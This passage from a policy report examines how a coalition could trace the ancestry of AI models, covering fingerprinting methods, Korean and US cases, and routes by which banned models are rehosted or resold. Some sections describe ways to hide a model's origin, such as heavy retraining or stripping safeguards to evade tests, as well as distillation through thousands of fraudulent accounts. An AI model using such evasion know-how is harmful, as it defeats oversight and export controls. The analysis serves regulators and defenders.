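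If Larch's developer were on the list, the clause would cover Alder, a merged model with a material share of Larch in it, and the student. It is the only rule discussed here that clearly covers all of them. It covers the student because it applies to what a model learned from as well as to the weights it contains.

The bill would also treat companies that make derivatives as "covered", along with companies based in China or on a government blacklist. If an American firm tuned one Chinese model for one customer, the Pentagon's guidance could then apply to everything the firm sells, including models it trained from scratch. This would discourage firms from modifying Chinese models far more than a rule about individual products would, but it would penalize a firm heavily even for a small experiment.

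The text does not define "material part" or make clear what happens over several generations, for example if one company tunes Kimi, a second distils the result and a third merges the distilled model into another model. The list of developers is also a little careless, since one entry is "the Chinese company Mistral-rival Minimax".

Section 1652 would supply some of the evidence by requiring contractors that sell AI to the Pentagon to file a "bill of materials" recording each model's supplier, origin, lineage and licence. They would have to deliver an updated version within 48 hours of a request. A coalition could ask the same of anyone who puts an AI product on the market. Honest companies would usually find the form easy to complete, but it would not stop a company from omitting Larch and hoping that no technical test detected it.

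Neither section is law. The Senate's armed services committee reported the bill on 15 June 2026. A month later, an attempt to bring it to the floor failed because it got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 required. LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) records another motion on 27 July.

### How far ancestry spreads

A rule that covers training data is hard to limit, because a growing share of the text on the web comes from AI. Suppose a firm in a member state trains a new model, with approval, on 10 trillion tokens of web text, and Larch generated 0.1% of them. That is 10 billion tokens, five times as many as the start-up collected on purpose, yet the firm never used Larch and couldn't identify its text. People then publish the new model's output, other developers train on it, and within a few years every recent model has been trained, directly or indirectly, on Larch's output.

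The words "material part" might exclude a tenth of one percent, but a threshold alone doesn't solve the problem. Any threshold on the number of tokens that covered the start-up would also cover the innocent firm, which took more from Larch. If the threshold were a share of training data, the start-up could get under it by mixing its million answers with more ordinary text.

The Commission does not count the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. This exclusion protects a firm that unknowingly trains on such data, but the start-up could easily exploit it by posting Larch's answers on a public website and then training on them.

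Deciding a model's nationality by its ancestry would also produce surprising results, because DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have collected so much text from American models. A Chinese model trained on enough of that text would be at least partly American, and an American product built on it would descend from American models through a Chinese one. Section 1651 avoids this problem because it uses ancestry only to exclude models. It bars a model with Chinese ancestry from the Pentagon even if the model also has American ancestry.

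A coalition of middle powers could copy that one-way rule, but it would hurt the coalition more. American frontier developers can avoid Chinese models if they have to. Developers in countries such as South Korea or France have fewer alternatives, because most of the best open-weight models and sources of synthetic data are American or Chinese. If both superpowers stayed outside the agreement, the rule might bar much of the coalition's own industry.

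### South Korea's contest for a domestic model

South Korea has already tried to enforce a definition of a domestic model. In August 2025 its science ministry picked five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, to compete for government computing power. It praised them for seeking to build models "from scratch", according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). The ministry held that fine-tuning a foreign model did not count, according to Digital Today.

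On 1 January 2026 Seok-hyun Ko, who runs the start-up Psionic AI, accused Upstage of deriving its Solar Open 100B from a model by China's Zhipu. He had compared one small group of parameters and found that parts of them were 96.8% similar. Upstage held a public session in Seoul the next day and disclosed its entire training record, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. The ministry later confirmed that Upstage had trained its own weights. Experts faulted how Upstage had credited other people's work, but considered this an ethical matter that did not affect whether it passed.

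Naver had a weaker case. Its model used a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen. A vision encoder turns images into something a language model can process. The weights of Naver's encoder and Qwen's were 99.5% similar, according to Finejin's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components*. Naver replied that it had comparable technology of its own and had chosen Qwen's for compatibility. Some in the industry pointed out that the project's guidelines required domestic design and pre-training but did not explicitly rule out borrowed parts.

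On 15 January the ministry eliminated Naver. According to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung told a briefing that a team had to initialise its own weights and then train them, but Naver had taken the encoder's weights "as-is" and left them frozen. Ryu added that using outside encoders was common during development. His explanation leaves it unclear how Naver would have fared if it had trained Alibaba's encoder a little further. The ministry promised clearer standards for later rounds, with scores that would depend on how much of the training a team had done itself.

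The ministry looked at where the weights came from and paid little attention to how much of the system they made up. Naver argued that the encoder was a small part of its system, and a compute test would probably have supported that. The stated rule also seems not to have covered distillation, so a student model that started from random weights and learned everything from Larch might have passed.

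Naver lost its place in a contest but could still sell its model. Under a market ban, its customers would have lost the model over the same finding, so a coalition would need to settle its standards before anyone builds on a foreign component. More encouragingly, Upstage could answer the accusation within a day because it had kept its records, which suggests that putting the burden of proof on developers need not ruin honest ones.

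### Cursor's model and Kimi

When the American company Cursor released its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026, it did not mention that the model was built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. According to a post in Cursor's forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, users then reported finding Kimi's name in a web address the software used. Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the base model.

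Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases of the company's own training. Cursor first continued the base model's general training, with an emphasis on code, and then had the model practise programming tasks on a large scale. For Composer 2.5, released in May on the same base, Cursor's share of the compute rose to 85%, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026).

If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor used three times as much compute on Composer 2 as Moonshot used on the base, which is nine times what the Commission's guideline requires. Cursor would be the provider under European rules, and the model would count as American by compute and almost certainly by substantial transformation. Section 1651 would still treat it as a derivative of Chinese AI and bar it from the Pentagon, and Cursor would become a covered company. No amount of further training would clearly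 change that, unless somebody decided that Moonshot's part was no longer material.

Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, and Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives 15.5 trillion training tokens, which works out at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The true figure may be twice that, because Moonshot made K2.5 by training its earlier K2 model on roughly 15 trillion more tokens. Even on the lower figure, Cursor added about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and brought the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the EU's systemic-risk threshold, although the base alone was well below it. The extra training would have been illegal inside a halt coalition, because it was ninety times the MIRI draft's cap for older models. Lawful derivatives there would look much more like Alder than Composer 2.

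Moonshot did not object to any of this. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it said it was proud to "provide the foundation" and that Cursor had access through the hosting company Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership. The model's licence requires companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue from a product built on it to display the name Kimi K2.5 prominently. So the developer of a free model can still have a commercial interest in what others make from it. A coalition that wants to reduce foreign developers' income would need to look for any payments from arrangements like these, as well as subscriptions and API contracts.

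### What a coalition could use instead

For models that contain foreign weights, a coalition could ignore nationality and add up the compute used to train the model and all its ancestors, much as the Commission's annex does. Alder's total is then 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP plus a negligible amount, which is thirty times the limit whoever owns it. Renaming the model or adding small fine-tunes cannot lower that total. The merged model also fails, because the foreign laboratory's 10²⁴ FLOP of further training was over the cap.

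Under the same sum, the rule for borrowed parts would be more lenient than South Korea's was. A foreign vision encoder that took less than 10²² FLOP to train could come in on a declaration, like any other small model. A derivative of a larger, uninspected model would stay barred until the original developer produced its training records. Otherwise a firm in a member state could bring in Larch's smaller sibling by tuning it for an hour. Some domestic companies would lose products because a foreign developer refused to cooperate, so they would have good reason to ask for the records before building on a foreign model.

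Distillation needs a separate rule. If the coalition added Larch's compute to the student's total, it would have to do the same for every model whose text is on the web. A test based on what the developer knew would be fairer. Developers would declare any data they had collected from another model or had reason to think came from one, including public datasets labelled with their source. The start-up would have to declare the answers to its million questions, even if it had posted them online first, and submit the student to a capability test. A firm that had only gathered ordinary web text would have nothing to declare. If the test showed that the student could process claims competently and do nothing more, the coalition could let it in, regardless of what it had learned from Larch.

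## Can anyone tell which model is running, or whose weights it was built from?

The total compute behind Alder puts it thirty times over the limit, but the coalition can calculate that total only if it knows that Alder came from Larch. If the seller doesn't declare Alder's origin, inspectors need fingerprinting, meaning technical tests that link a model or its outputs to the model it came from.

The tests an inspector can run depend on whether they can get the model's weights. The insurer keeps Alder's weights on its own machines in a member state, so an inspector can demand a copy and compare it with the weights that Larch's developer published. A company abroad that sells answers through an API shows its customers only the answers.

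### Comparing two sets of weights

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small units. Random numbers set their starting weights, so the first unit in one model has no particular connection to the first unit in another. Fine-tuning changes each unit a little but leaves it in its place. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turn this into a statistical test:

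1. Take the same layer from both models and treat each unit as a row of weights.
2. Compare every row in one model with every row in the other, then pair them off so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Measure whether the pairing keeps the original order, using the rank correlation *ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*h*(*h*² − 1)), where *h* is the number of units and *d* is the difference in position between a unit and its partner.
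4. Convert *ρ* into a p-value, the probability of so orderly a pairing if the models had started from separate random weights. Then combine the p-values from all the layers.

With four units, a perfect match gives *ρ* = 1. If units 1 to 4 pair with units 3, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences add up to 10 and *ρ* is 0. Four units would match perfectly by chance once in 24 tries, but the models in this study have about 11,000 units per layer.

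Zhu and colleagues tested every pair among 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 7B. The test identified all 69 related pairs out of 210, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, started from Llama 2's weights and was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2 itself. Unrelated pairs got unremarkable p-values, such as 0.60, as did two models trained on the same data from different starting weights. An inspector can choose the false-alarm rate by setting the p-value threshold. A threshold of one in a million should wrongly flag one unrelated pair in a million.

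This version needs two models of the same design. A second version compares how the units respond to the same text, so it works on models of different designs and can identify individual borrowed layers. It identified the layers Meta had taken from Llama 3.1 8B to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Its p-values aren't mathematically guaranteed to be valid, though they behaved as expected on the 141 unrelated pairs.

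### Comparing what happens inside

*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that compares what two models do internally when they read the same text. An inspector feeds 200 statements to each model and records the activity in one layer, which gives several thousand numbers per statement. For each model, the inspector then makes a 200 × 200 table of how similarly the model responds to each pair of statements. A score from 0 to 1 measures how closely the two tables agree. Because the tables are always the same size, the two models need not have the same number of units.

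In REEF's original experiments, relatives of Llama 2 7B scored 0.96 on average and unrelated models 0.24. Later tests found a much smaller gap. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested REEF on the base and chat versions of seven model families. Related pairs averaged 0.84 and unrelated pairs 0.72, and the two ranges overlapped. Every unrelated pair scored above 0.5, the threshold below which REEF treats models as unrelated.

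Part of the problem is that with only 200 statements and thousands of numbers for each, even two sets of random numbers can score 0.98. Tang and colleagues corrected for this, and one small Qwen model still looked more like a separately trained Qwen model than like its own chat version. They suspect that models trained on similar text come to represent it in similar ways. *FNF* (2026) likewise got 0.91 for ChatGLM2 and Llama 3, which are unrelated. Both papers promote rival methods, but *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) found something similar when it used REEF to identify the parents of 22 models. REEF ranked the right parent first for 15 of them and in the top three for 21. It seems useful for narrowing down the possible parents, but too unreliable to prove which one a model was built from.

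Zhang and Goldstein compared five methods on the LeaFBench benchmark in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025). LeaFBench contains 149 models built on seven base models, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025).

| Method | What it compares | Related pairs found, at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Reactions to small changes in the input | 37% |
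| REEF | Internal activity on the same text | 63% |
| HuRef | Combinations of weight matrices | 94% |
| PDF | How widely the weights vary in each layer | 99% |
| MDIR, their own | The weights that represent each token | 100% |

The methods that read the weights directly did best, and they need little computing. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that samples a few hundred megabytes of a published model and takes about two minutes, so one computer could screen some 700 models a day. The tool named the right parent for all 13 models in its main test and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with wrong parents. With only 107 comparisons, though, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%.

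The same tool can estimate each parent model's share of a merged model, because merged weights are roughly a weighted average of the parents' weights. For one merged model, the developer had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It needs a list of possible parents, so it could miss a foreign model missing from the list.

A match in the weights shows that two models share ancestry, but not who took what from whom. If two firms separately adapted the same lawful base model, their models would match even if only one firm later broke the limit. Investigators would have to use release dates and training records to work out what happened.

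### Asking questions and reading the answers

An inspector who can only send questions to a model can use very simple ones to help identify it. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and each tends to favor different answers. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47.

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, built a test on this habit. It makes ten such requests, for a number, a colour, an animal and so on, in each of four languages, and repeats each up to 30 times. For each request in each language, it measures the distance between two models' answers, which is 0 if they give the same answers at the same rates and 1 if they have no answers in common. The score is the average distance over all 40 combinations of request and language. Collecting answers from 165 models cost about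 $34.

The test rejects 7.3% of true matches and accepts 7.3% of false ones when its threshold is set to make the two error rates equal. Palmyra X5, which the American company Writer markets as its own model, gave answers as close to those of an open-weight Qwen model as two samples from a single model usually are. Bruckner treats this as a statistical finding and accuses nobody of fraud.

The test is weaker in the situations that matter most for a ban. Nvidia made one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, yet the model's answers were closer to Qwen's, probably because Nvidia had trained it heavily afterwards. When used only to identify a model's family, the test was right 59.5% of the time. In 10 of 34 cases, the same model at two hosts looked different enough to be mistaken for two models. Bruckner also had to leave out models that always reason before they answer.

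Bruckner describes two other query tests. LLMmap tells 42 model versions apart with eight specially designed questions. A classifier by Sun and colleagues recognises writing style and names the right model 97% of the time, but it chooses among only five models and needs long answers. *Stemma* (2026) explains another test, model provenance testing, which gives two models the same prompts and counts how often they produce the same next token.

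All tests of this kind have the same weakness as REEF. Similar training data can make unrelated models look alike, and specialised training can make a model look unrelated to the one it was built from. Zhu and colleagues found that the predictions of CodeLlama, which Meta made from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than Amber's did, even though Amber is an unrelated model.

### The order of the training data

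*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids this weakness by looking for a trace of the original model's training order, which only its descendants share. Developers shuffle their training data, and a model memorizes text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training. The inspector takes passages from Larch's training data, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one, and checks whether that probability rises with the passage's place in the shuffled order. An unrelated model might have been trained on the same passages, but there is no reason for it to assign higher probabilities to those that came later in Larch's training.

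In a trial on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo, the test gave a p-value of 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text: 100,000 tokens for each Pythia model and 5 million for each OLMo model. It also works on services that return only text, without probabilities.

Enforcing a ban this way is difficult because only Larch's developer knows the order of the training data. The developer might help catch someone who stole its model, but it would be unlikely to help a coalition keep that model out. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose the order of only part of the data, such as Wikipedia articles. A coalition could demand this from foreign developers who want to sell a smaller, lawful model, and then recognise that model's descendants later.

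### Planted marks

A developer can also plant a fingerprint before release by training the model to answer a secret phrase with a particular reply. In *UTF* (2024), the phrase is 11 to 15 tokens that the model hardly ever saw in training, and the reply is five more such tokens. A good fingerprint has to produce the reply when the model is given the phrase, keep it out of answers to ordinary questions, survive further training and leave the model as capable as before. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that preserving capability is easy. Llama 2 13B scored 55.05% on a set of standard tests before fingerprinting and 55.07% afterwards.

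Watermarks are put in the text instead. The software that runs the model nudges its choice of words into a pattern that anyone with the key can detect. This is less useful here, because anyone running downloaded weights can choose software that doesn't add a watermark. A base model can also learn to produce watermarks itself, but fine-tuning often destroys them.

Larch's developer has no reason to plant a mark for the coalition's benefit, but developers of lawful models do if the coalition keeps a register. An inspector can then use a secret key to check whether a service is running the registered model it claims to run, rather than whether it is running a banned one. A seller who has swapped in Larch can't produce the reply that the registered model was trained to give to the key. If the key leaks, someone could train another model to give the same reply, so the regulator would have to guard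 the key and replace it from time to time.

### Traces of a teacher

The start-up's student model is harder to trace because it contains none of Larch's weights. Zhu and colleagues count a student and its teacher as independent models, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that no method that reads weights can detect distillation.

The remaining evidence is the student's behaviour. DeepSeek has published small Qwen and Llama models that it trained on answers from its R1 model, which was itself built from DeepSeek-V3. *TokenPrint* (2026) measured how often various models would begin an answer with the same token as V3. DeepSeek's students agreed with V3 between 77% and 85% of the time, but Qwen3 14B, which is not one of those students, agreed 86% of the time, and InternLM 85%. Any threshold low enough to flag all the students would therefore flag these two models as well.

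Comparing copies of the start-up's model from before and after the training may work better. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with V3 69% of the time, and the student that DeepSeek made from it agreed 79% of the time. An inspector with both copies of the start-up's model could look for a similar rise, though similar text from another source might explain it.

### What further training and deliberate removal do

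Ordinary further training does little to hide where weights came from. The independence test still detected Llemma's origin after 750 billion tokens of further training. Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect one OLMo model's first pass through its data after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, though they needed 256 million tokens of queries. Further training changes a model's behaviour faster than it removes these traces, as happened with Nvidia's model.

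Removing a model's safeguards can also make some tests less reliable. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies models by the internal pattern behind their refusals. The pattern survives fine-tuning, compression and merging, but it is vulnerable to attacks that break the model's safety training. The test might therefore miss a copy of Larch without safeguards, which is the kind the coalition would most want to find.

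Somebody who deliberately hides a model's ancestry is more likely to escape detection. The simpler test by Zhu and colleagues fails if the file is changed in ways that leave the model's answers the same. Their second version still recognised a relative of Llama 2 after they had retrained any one of its 32 layers from scratch. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that published attacks have beaten several fingerprints that researchers had thought robust, and they make no guarantee against an opponent who can afford heavy retraining. Tang and colleagues report that their new method withstands attackers who adapt to it, but REEF's first results also looked robust, so this finding may not hold up.

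Hiding a model's origin can make it perform worse. Of the Pythia models that Kuditipudi and colleagues found hardest to detect, three had become much worse at predicting text than the model they came from. A criminal may accept a weaker model, but a software company with paying customers probably wouldn't.

### How often a flag would be right

Suppose the coalition screens 10,000 AI products, of which 5% contain a banned model. Its test performs about as well as PDF did on LeaFBench, detecting 99% of the banned products and wrongly flagging 1% of the lawful ones. It therefore flags 495 of the 500 banned products and 95 of the 9,500 lawful ones. About 84% of the 590 flags are correct, and the companies behind the other 95 products are wrongly accused.

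The table repeats the calculation for weaker tests and for a market with fewer banned products.

| Test | Flags that are right, if 5% of products are banned | If 1% are banned |
|---|---|---|
| 99% detection, 1% false alarms | 84% | 50% |
| 63% detection, 1% false alarms (REEF on LeaFBench) | 77% | 39% |
| 93% detection, 7% false alarms (Bruckner's short questions) | 40% | 11% |

If the ban works, banned products will become rarer, so a larger share of accusations will be false. A longer list of banned models also increases the chance of a false match. If inspectors compare each product with 50 banned models, and each comparison has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of lawful products will falsely match at least one.

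Some provenance tests are unreliable when a model is compared with many candidates. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most tests rely on thresholds that researchers found by experiment, or name the most similar candidate. The second kind always names a candidate, even when the true parent isn't on the list. The independence test is much more reliable, because a p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁰ is still overwhelming evidence after correcting for thousands of comparisons.

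A second test would also help. If it had the same error rates as the first, and the two tests' errors were unrelated, only one of the 95 honest companies would fail both. Two tests of behaviour would tend to be wrong about the same companies, so the second should be a test of the weights.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 4 July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed on the code-sharing site GitHub that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model by expanding Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5-14B and training it further. Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch.

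The evidence came from the method that the table of LeaFBench results calls PDF. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) measured how widely the numbers vary within each of four weight matrices in every layer of each model. This gives four curves per model, running from the first layer to the last. The correlations between Pangu's curves and Qwen's were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models they compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7.

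Huawei's published code also contained a 2024 copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the business site TMTPost. A former employee claimed that Pangu reused elements of Qwen, according to ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025).

Huawei denied it the next day. Its laboratory said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", in a statement quoted in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). It acknowledged using open-source code and said it had labelled this properly, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. That would explain the copyright notice, since a company can use another's code without using its weights. The analysis then disappeared from GitHub. HonestAGI had posted it there without naming an author, but the version released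 as a paper lists six. Bin Adil and Aamir complain that the international press covered the dispute while no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

The 0.927 correlation is suspicious but hard to interpret. Models within the Qwen family, some of them trained separately, reached correlations of up to 0.9 with one another, so a high score need not mean copied weights. A curve with one point per layer also contains far less information than thousands of matched units, and any two smoothly rising curves will correlate, whatever the cause. Chen, Shang and Liu later found in *Who Built This Model?* (2026) that the method gives high scores to related models, as it should, but also to some independent ones. On LeaFBench, however, it made very few mistakes. The evidence would justify investigating Pangu but falls well short of proof.

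The Korean start-up Upstage answered a similar accusation within a day by opening its training records. Huawei issued only a statement, so people had to decide whether to take its word.

### What a court would need

Courts want to know how often a method is wrong. American federal judges, for example, consider a technique's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence. The methods differ a good deal in what they could establish.

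| Evidence | What it could show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Independence test on weights | Two models share an ancestor, almost beyond doubt | Which came first, and whether the seller knew |
| Similar internal activity (REEF) | Reason to look further | Whether the models merely learned from similar text |
| Answers to short questions | A service probably runs a particular model | Whether the host's software or later training changed the answers |
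| Order of the training data | A model descends from one particular training run | Whether the developer's record is genuine |
| Planted mark | A model gives a reply that only the marked one should know | Whether the key leaked |
| Resemblance to a teacher | Very little by itself | Whether the student ever used the teacher's answers |

Under the presumption against foreign models, a flag that is right 84% of the time, or even 40%, is good enough for a regulator to ask a company for its records. It would be a poor reason to fine the company or take its product off the market.

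The most useful records are training logs, along with the data, its order, the computing bills and the saved copies of the weights that inspectors would need for the reruns Shavit proposes. The first saved copy matters most, because if it contains fresh random numbers, the model did not start from Larch. A company that can't produce such a copy has failed to meet the burden of proof, though this alone does not prove wrongdoing.

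The Senate's defence bill would require contractors to provide an AI bill of materials, which lists a product's models and the models those were built from. This would make testing easier. The inspector could compare the accounting package with the one model declared for it, rather than with every banned model, which would remove most of the false alarms that come from a long list. A seller who left Larch off the bill of materials would also have made a false declaration, which may be simpler to prosecute than the use of Larch.

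Such records are rare today. More than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository, have no parent model listed, according to research that Bin Adil and Aamir cite. Even honest records can be wrong. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that a Pythia model popular with researchers had almost certainly been trained on a different version of its dataset than the one documented.

Nearly all the evidence against the start-up's student model would come from records. Larch's developer could confirm the million questions but is unlikely to answer a coalition inspector's letters. The inspector could, however, obtain the start-up's own accounts. At $5 per million tokens, for example, the two billion tokens of answers would have cost $10,000, and somebody must have approved the payment.

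## How could banned models be relabelled, rehosted or resold?

The start-up bought its answers directly from Larch's developer, and the purchase left an invoice. Most buyers would get a banned model through someone else, such as a cloud host, a company in a third country, a reseller or the maker of another product. Chinese models already reach American and European users by all four routes, mostly legally.

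### Four routes into a closed market

**Rehosting** is done more openly than relabelling or resale. Microsoft and Amazon added DeepSeek-R1 to their cloud catalogues within two weeks of its release in January 2025. Other companies run Chinese models themselves. Airbnb's Qwen assistant, which runs on American servers, handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that they had not paid any Chinese developer.

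Rehosting therefore deprives the developer of income and customers' data, but leaves all of the model's capabilities on the market. The developer may still keep some of the income. The House Committee on Homeland Security found that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements with Chinese developers, and Moonshot had a commercial arrangement with the company that hosted Kimi for Cursor.

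**A company in a third country** can sell the model under its own name. MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, offers its video generator Hailuo abroad through a Singapore company, Nanonoble. That link was easy to find, and Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery named both companies in a 2025 copyright suit. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that MiniMax also set up a shell company, with no visible connection to its parent, to resell American models.

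Moving a whole firm to a member state is different from opening a sales office there, because the training moves too. Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up that makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. If Singapore belonged to the coalition, the move would make Manus a compliant developer only if it did all its training there under inspection. Any training that continued in a non-member state would still be outside the agreement.

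**Aggregators** such as OpenRouter send some requests to a host in the customer's own country and others to the developer's servers abroad, so the same model can be rehosted or imported depending on a setting. Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker that also develops AI, gained users for its MiMo models through aggregators. Anthropic found that Xiaomi saved users' conversations and ran them through Anthropic's Claude models to produce training data. Many of these conversations came through aggregators popular in the United States and Europe, and they contained names, contact details and company data. Xiaomi initially offered one of the models for free, which shows that a developer can benefit from a foreign market before it earns anything there.

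**Embedding** puts the model inside another product, as Cursor did with Kimi. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger has since promised to be clearer about where future models come from, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Embedded models are also slow to remove, and DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model in a larger system could take six months.

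| Route | Developer's income | Developer's access to data | Model's capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehosting | Mostly ends | Ends | Stay on the market |
| Company in a third country | Continues | Usually continues | Stay on the market |
| Aggregator | Continues if the developer hosts the model | Continues if the developer hosts the model | Stay on the market |
| Embedding | Continues if the product uses the developer's API | Continues if the product uses the developer's API | Stay on the market, often without customers knowing |

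Rehosting defeats a ban meant for safety, but it mostly doesn't defeat one meant to put pressure on the developer. The other three routes can defeat both kinds of ban.

### How American models reach China

The best evidence of how much would get past a ban comes from trade in the opposite direction, in American models that their developers do not sell in China.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models in places where the developers don't offer it, without documenting where the answers come from. The researchers started with 2,113 papers that had published code, from two AI conferences in 2024. Of the 92 projects that used a language model's API, 21 relied on at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched elsewhere for the same web addresses and found 17 services, which 187 papers had used. Most of the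 papers' authors worked in places with restricted access, such as China. Individuals who did not properly identify themselves ran 15 of the services, and four services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

The researchers then used the fingerprinting tool LLMmap to test eight models at each of three services. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. Two of the services apparently answered requests for GPT-5 with a small model from Zhipu's GLM family.

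That 46% may not be the true rate of cheating. Only four of the 11 mismatches pointed to another company's model. The other seven pointed to a different model from the same developer, and in four of those it was newer or larger than the one advertised, which a cheating service would have little reason to supply. Some mismatches may be the tool's mistakes, although it wrongly flagged only 3% of honest results in a controlled trial. The tool may also have missed problems. At all three services, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right fingerprint but scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 84% through Google's own API. The researchers could not establish why. The three services were chosen partly for their popularity, so the rate may not hold for the other 14.

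The study shows that a model's name on an invoice is weak evidence of what a reseller supplies. A reseller that can pass off GLM as GPT-5 could also pass off Larch as a lawful model. Buying through a developer's own API doesn't prove which model is answering either. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and returned the answers as Kimi's.

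Researchers are only a small part of this market. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian (2026) describes resellers who charge 70 to 90% less than Anthropic. They pool subscriptions and free credits, and some use stolen credit cards or substitute cheaper models for Claude. Chinese developers told her that resellers profit by selling their customers' conversations. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cautions that her account relies largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence. Anthropic later reported that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought transcripts of Claude conversations from intermediaries, which supports part of her account.

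### Distillation through false accounts

AI laboratories use the same resellers on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers.

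By September, Anthropic had traced further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. The largest was Alibaba's, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. Its exchanges and those of Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi add up to about 190 million, roughly twelve times the February total, though better detection may explain part of the increase. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

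Anthropic competes with these companies and has long argued for tighter export controls. American security agencies have made similar accusations, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of the disclosures measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI overall.

Better defences seem to work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods cut the data collected by 90 to 99%. Zhou reports that the company banned tens of thousands of accounts and acknowledged lost revenue and some disruption to legitimate users. But even a 99% cut can leave a lot of data. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, a laboratory could collect a million answers, as many as the start-up took from Larch, in about five weeks if 1% got through, or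 in four days if 10% did.

These defences also work only if the developer wants to keep customers out. Larch's developer would want to sell to the coalition and might help resellers reach it. But the coalition would have an advantage over Anthropic, because its governments could prosecute buyers, whereas Qian found that the Chinese government has little interest in stopping its own developers from using American models. A hospital with auditors would probably not send patient records to an anonymous reseller to save money. The remaining customers would mostly be individuals, small firms and criminals. Failing to stop them would do little to relieve the economic pressure on Larch's developer, but criminals are the users a safety ban most needs to stop.

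### Ownership rules

Until September 2025, a Chinese company could buy access to Anthropic's models through a subsidiary in a third country. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report that more and more Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore were being used to get around American controls. Anthropic tried to close this route with *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), which bars companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places Anthropic does not serve, wherever the subsidiary operates. The rule could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025).

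Anthropic has not published how many companies it cut off, so the rule's effect is unclear. The rule probably works on large subsidiaries with public accounts. The 2026 campaigns came after the rule and relied on false identities, which an ownership test cannot detect.

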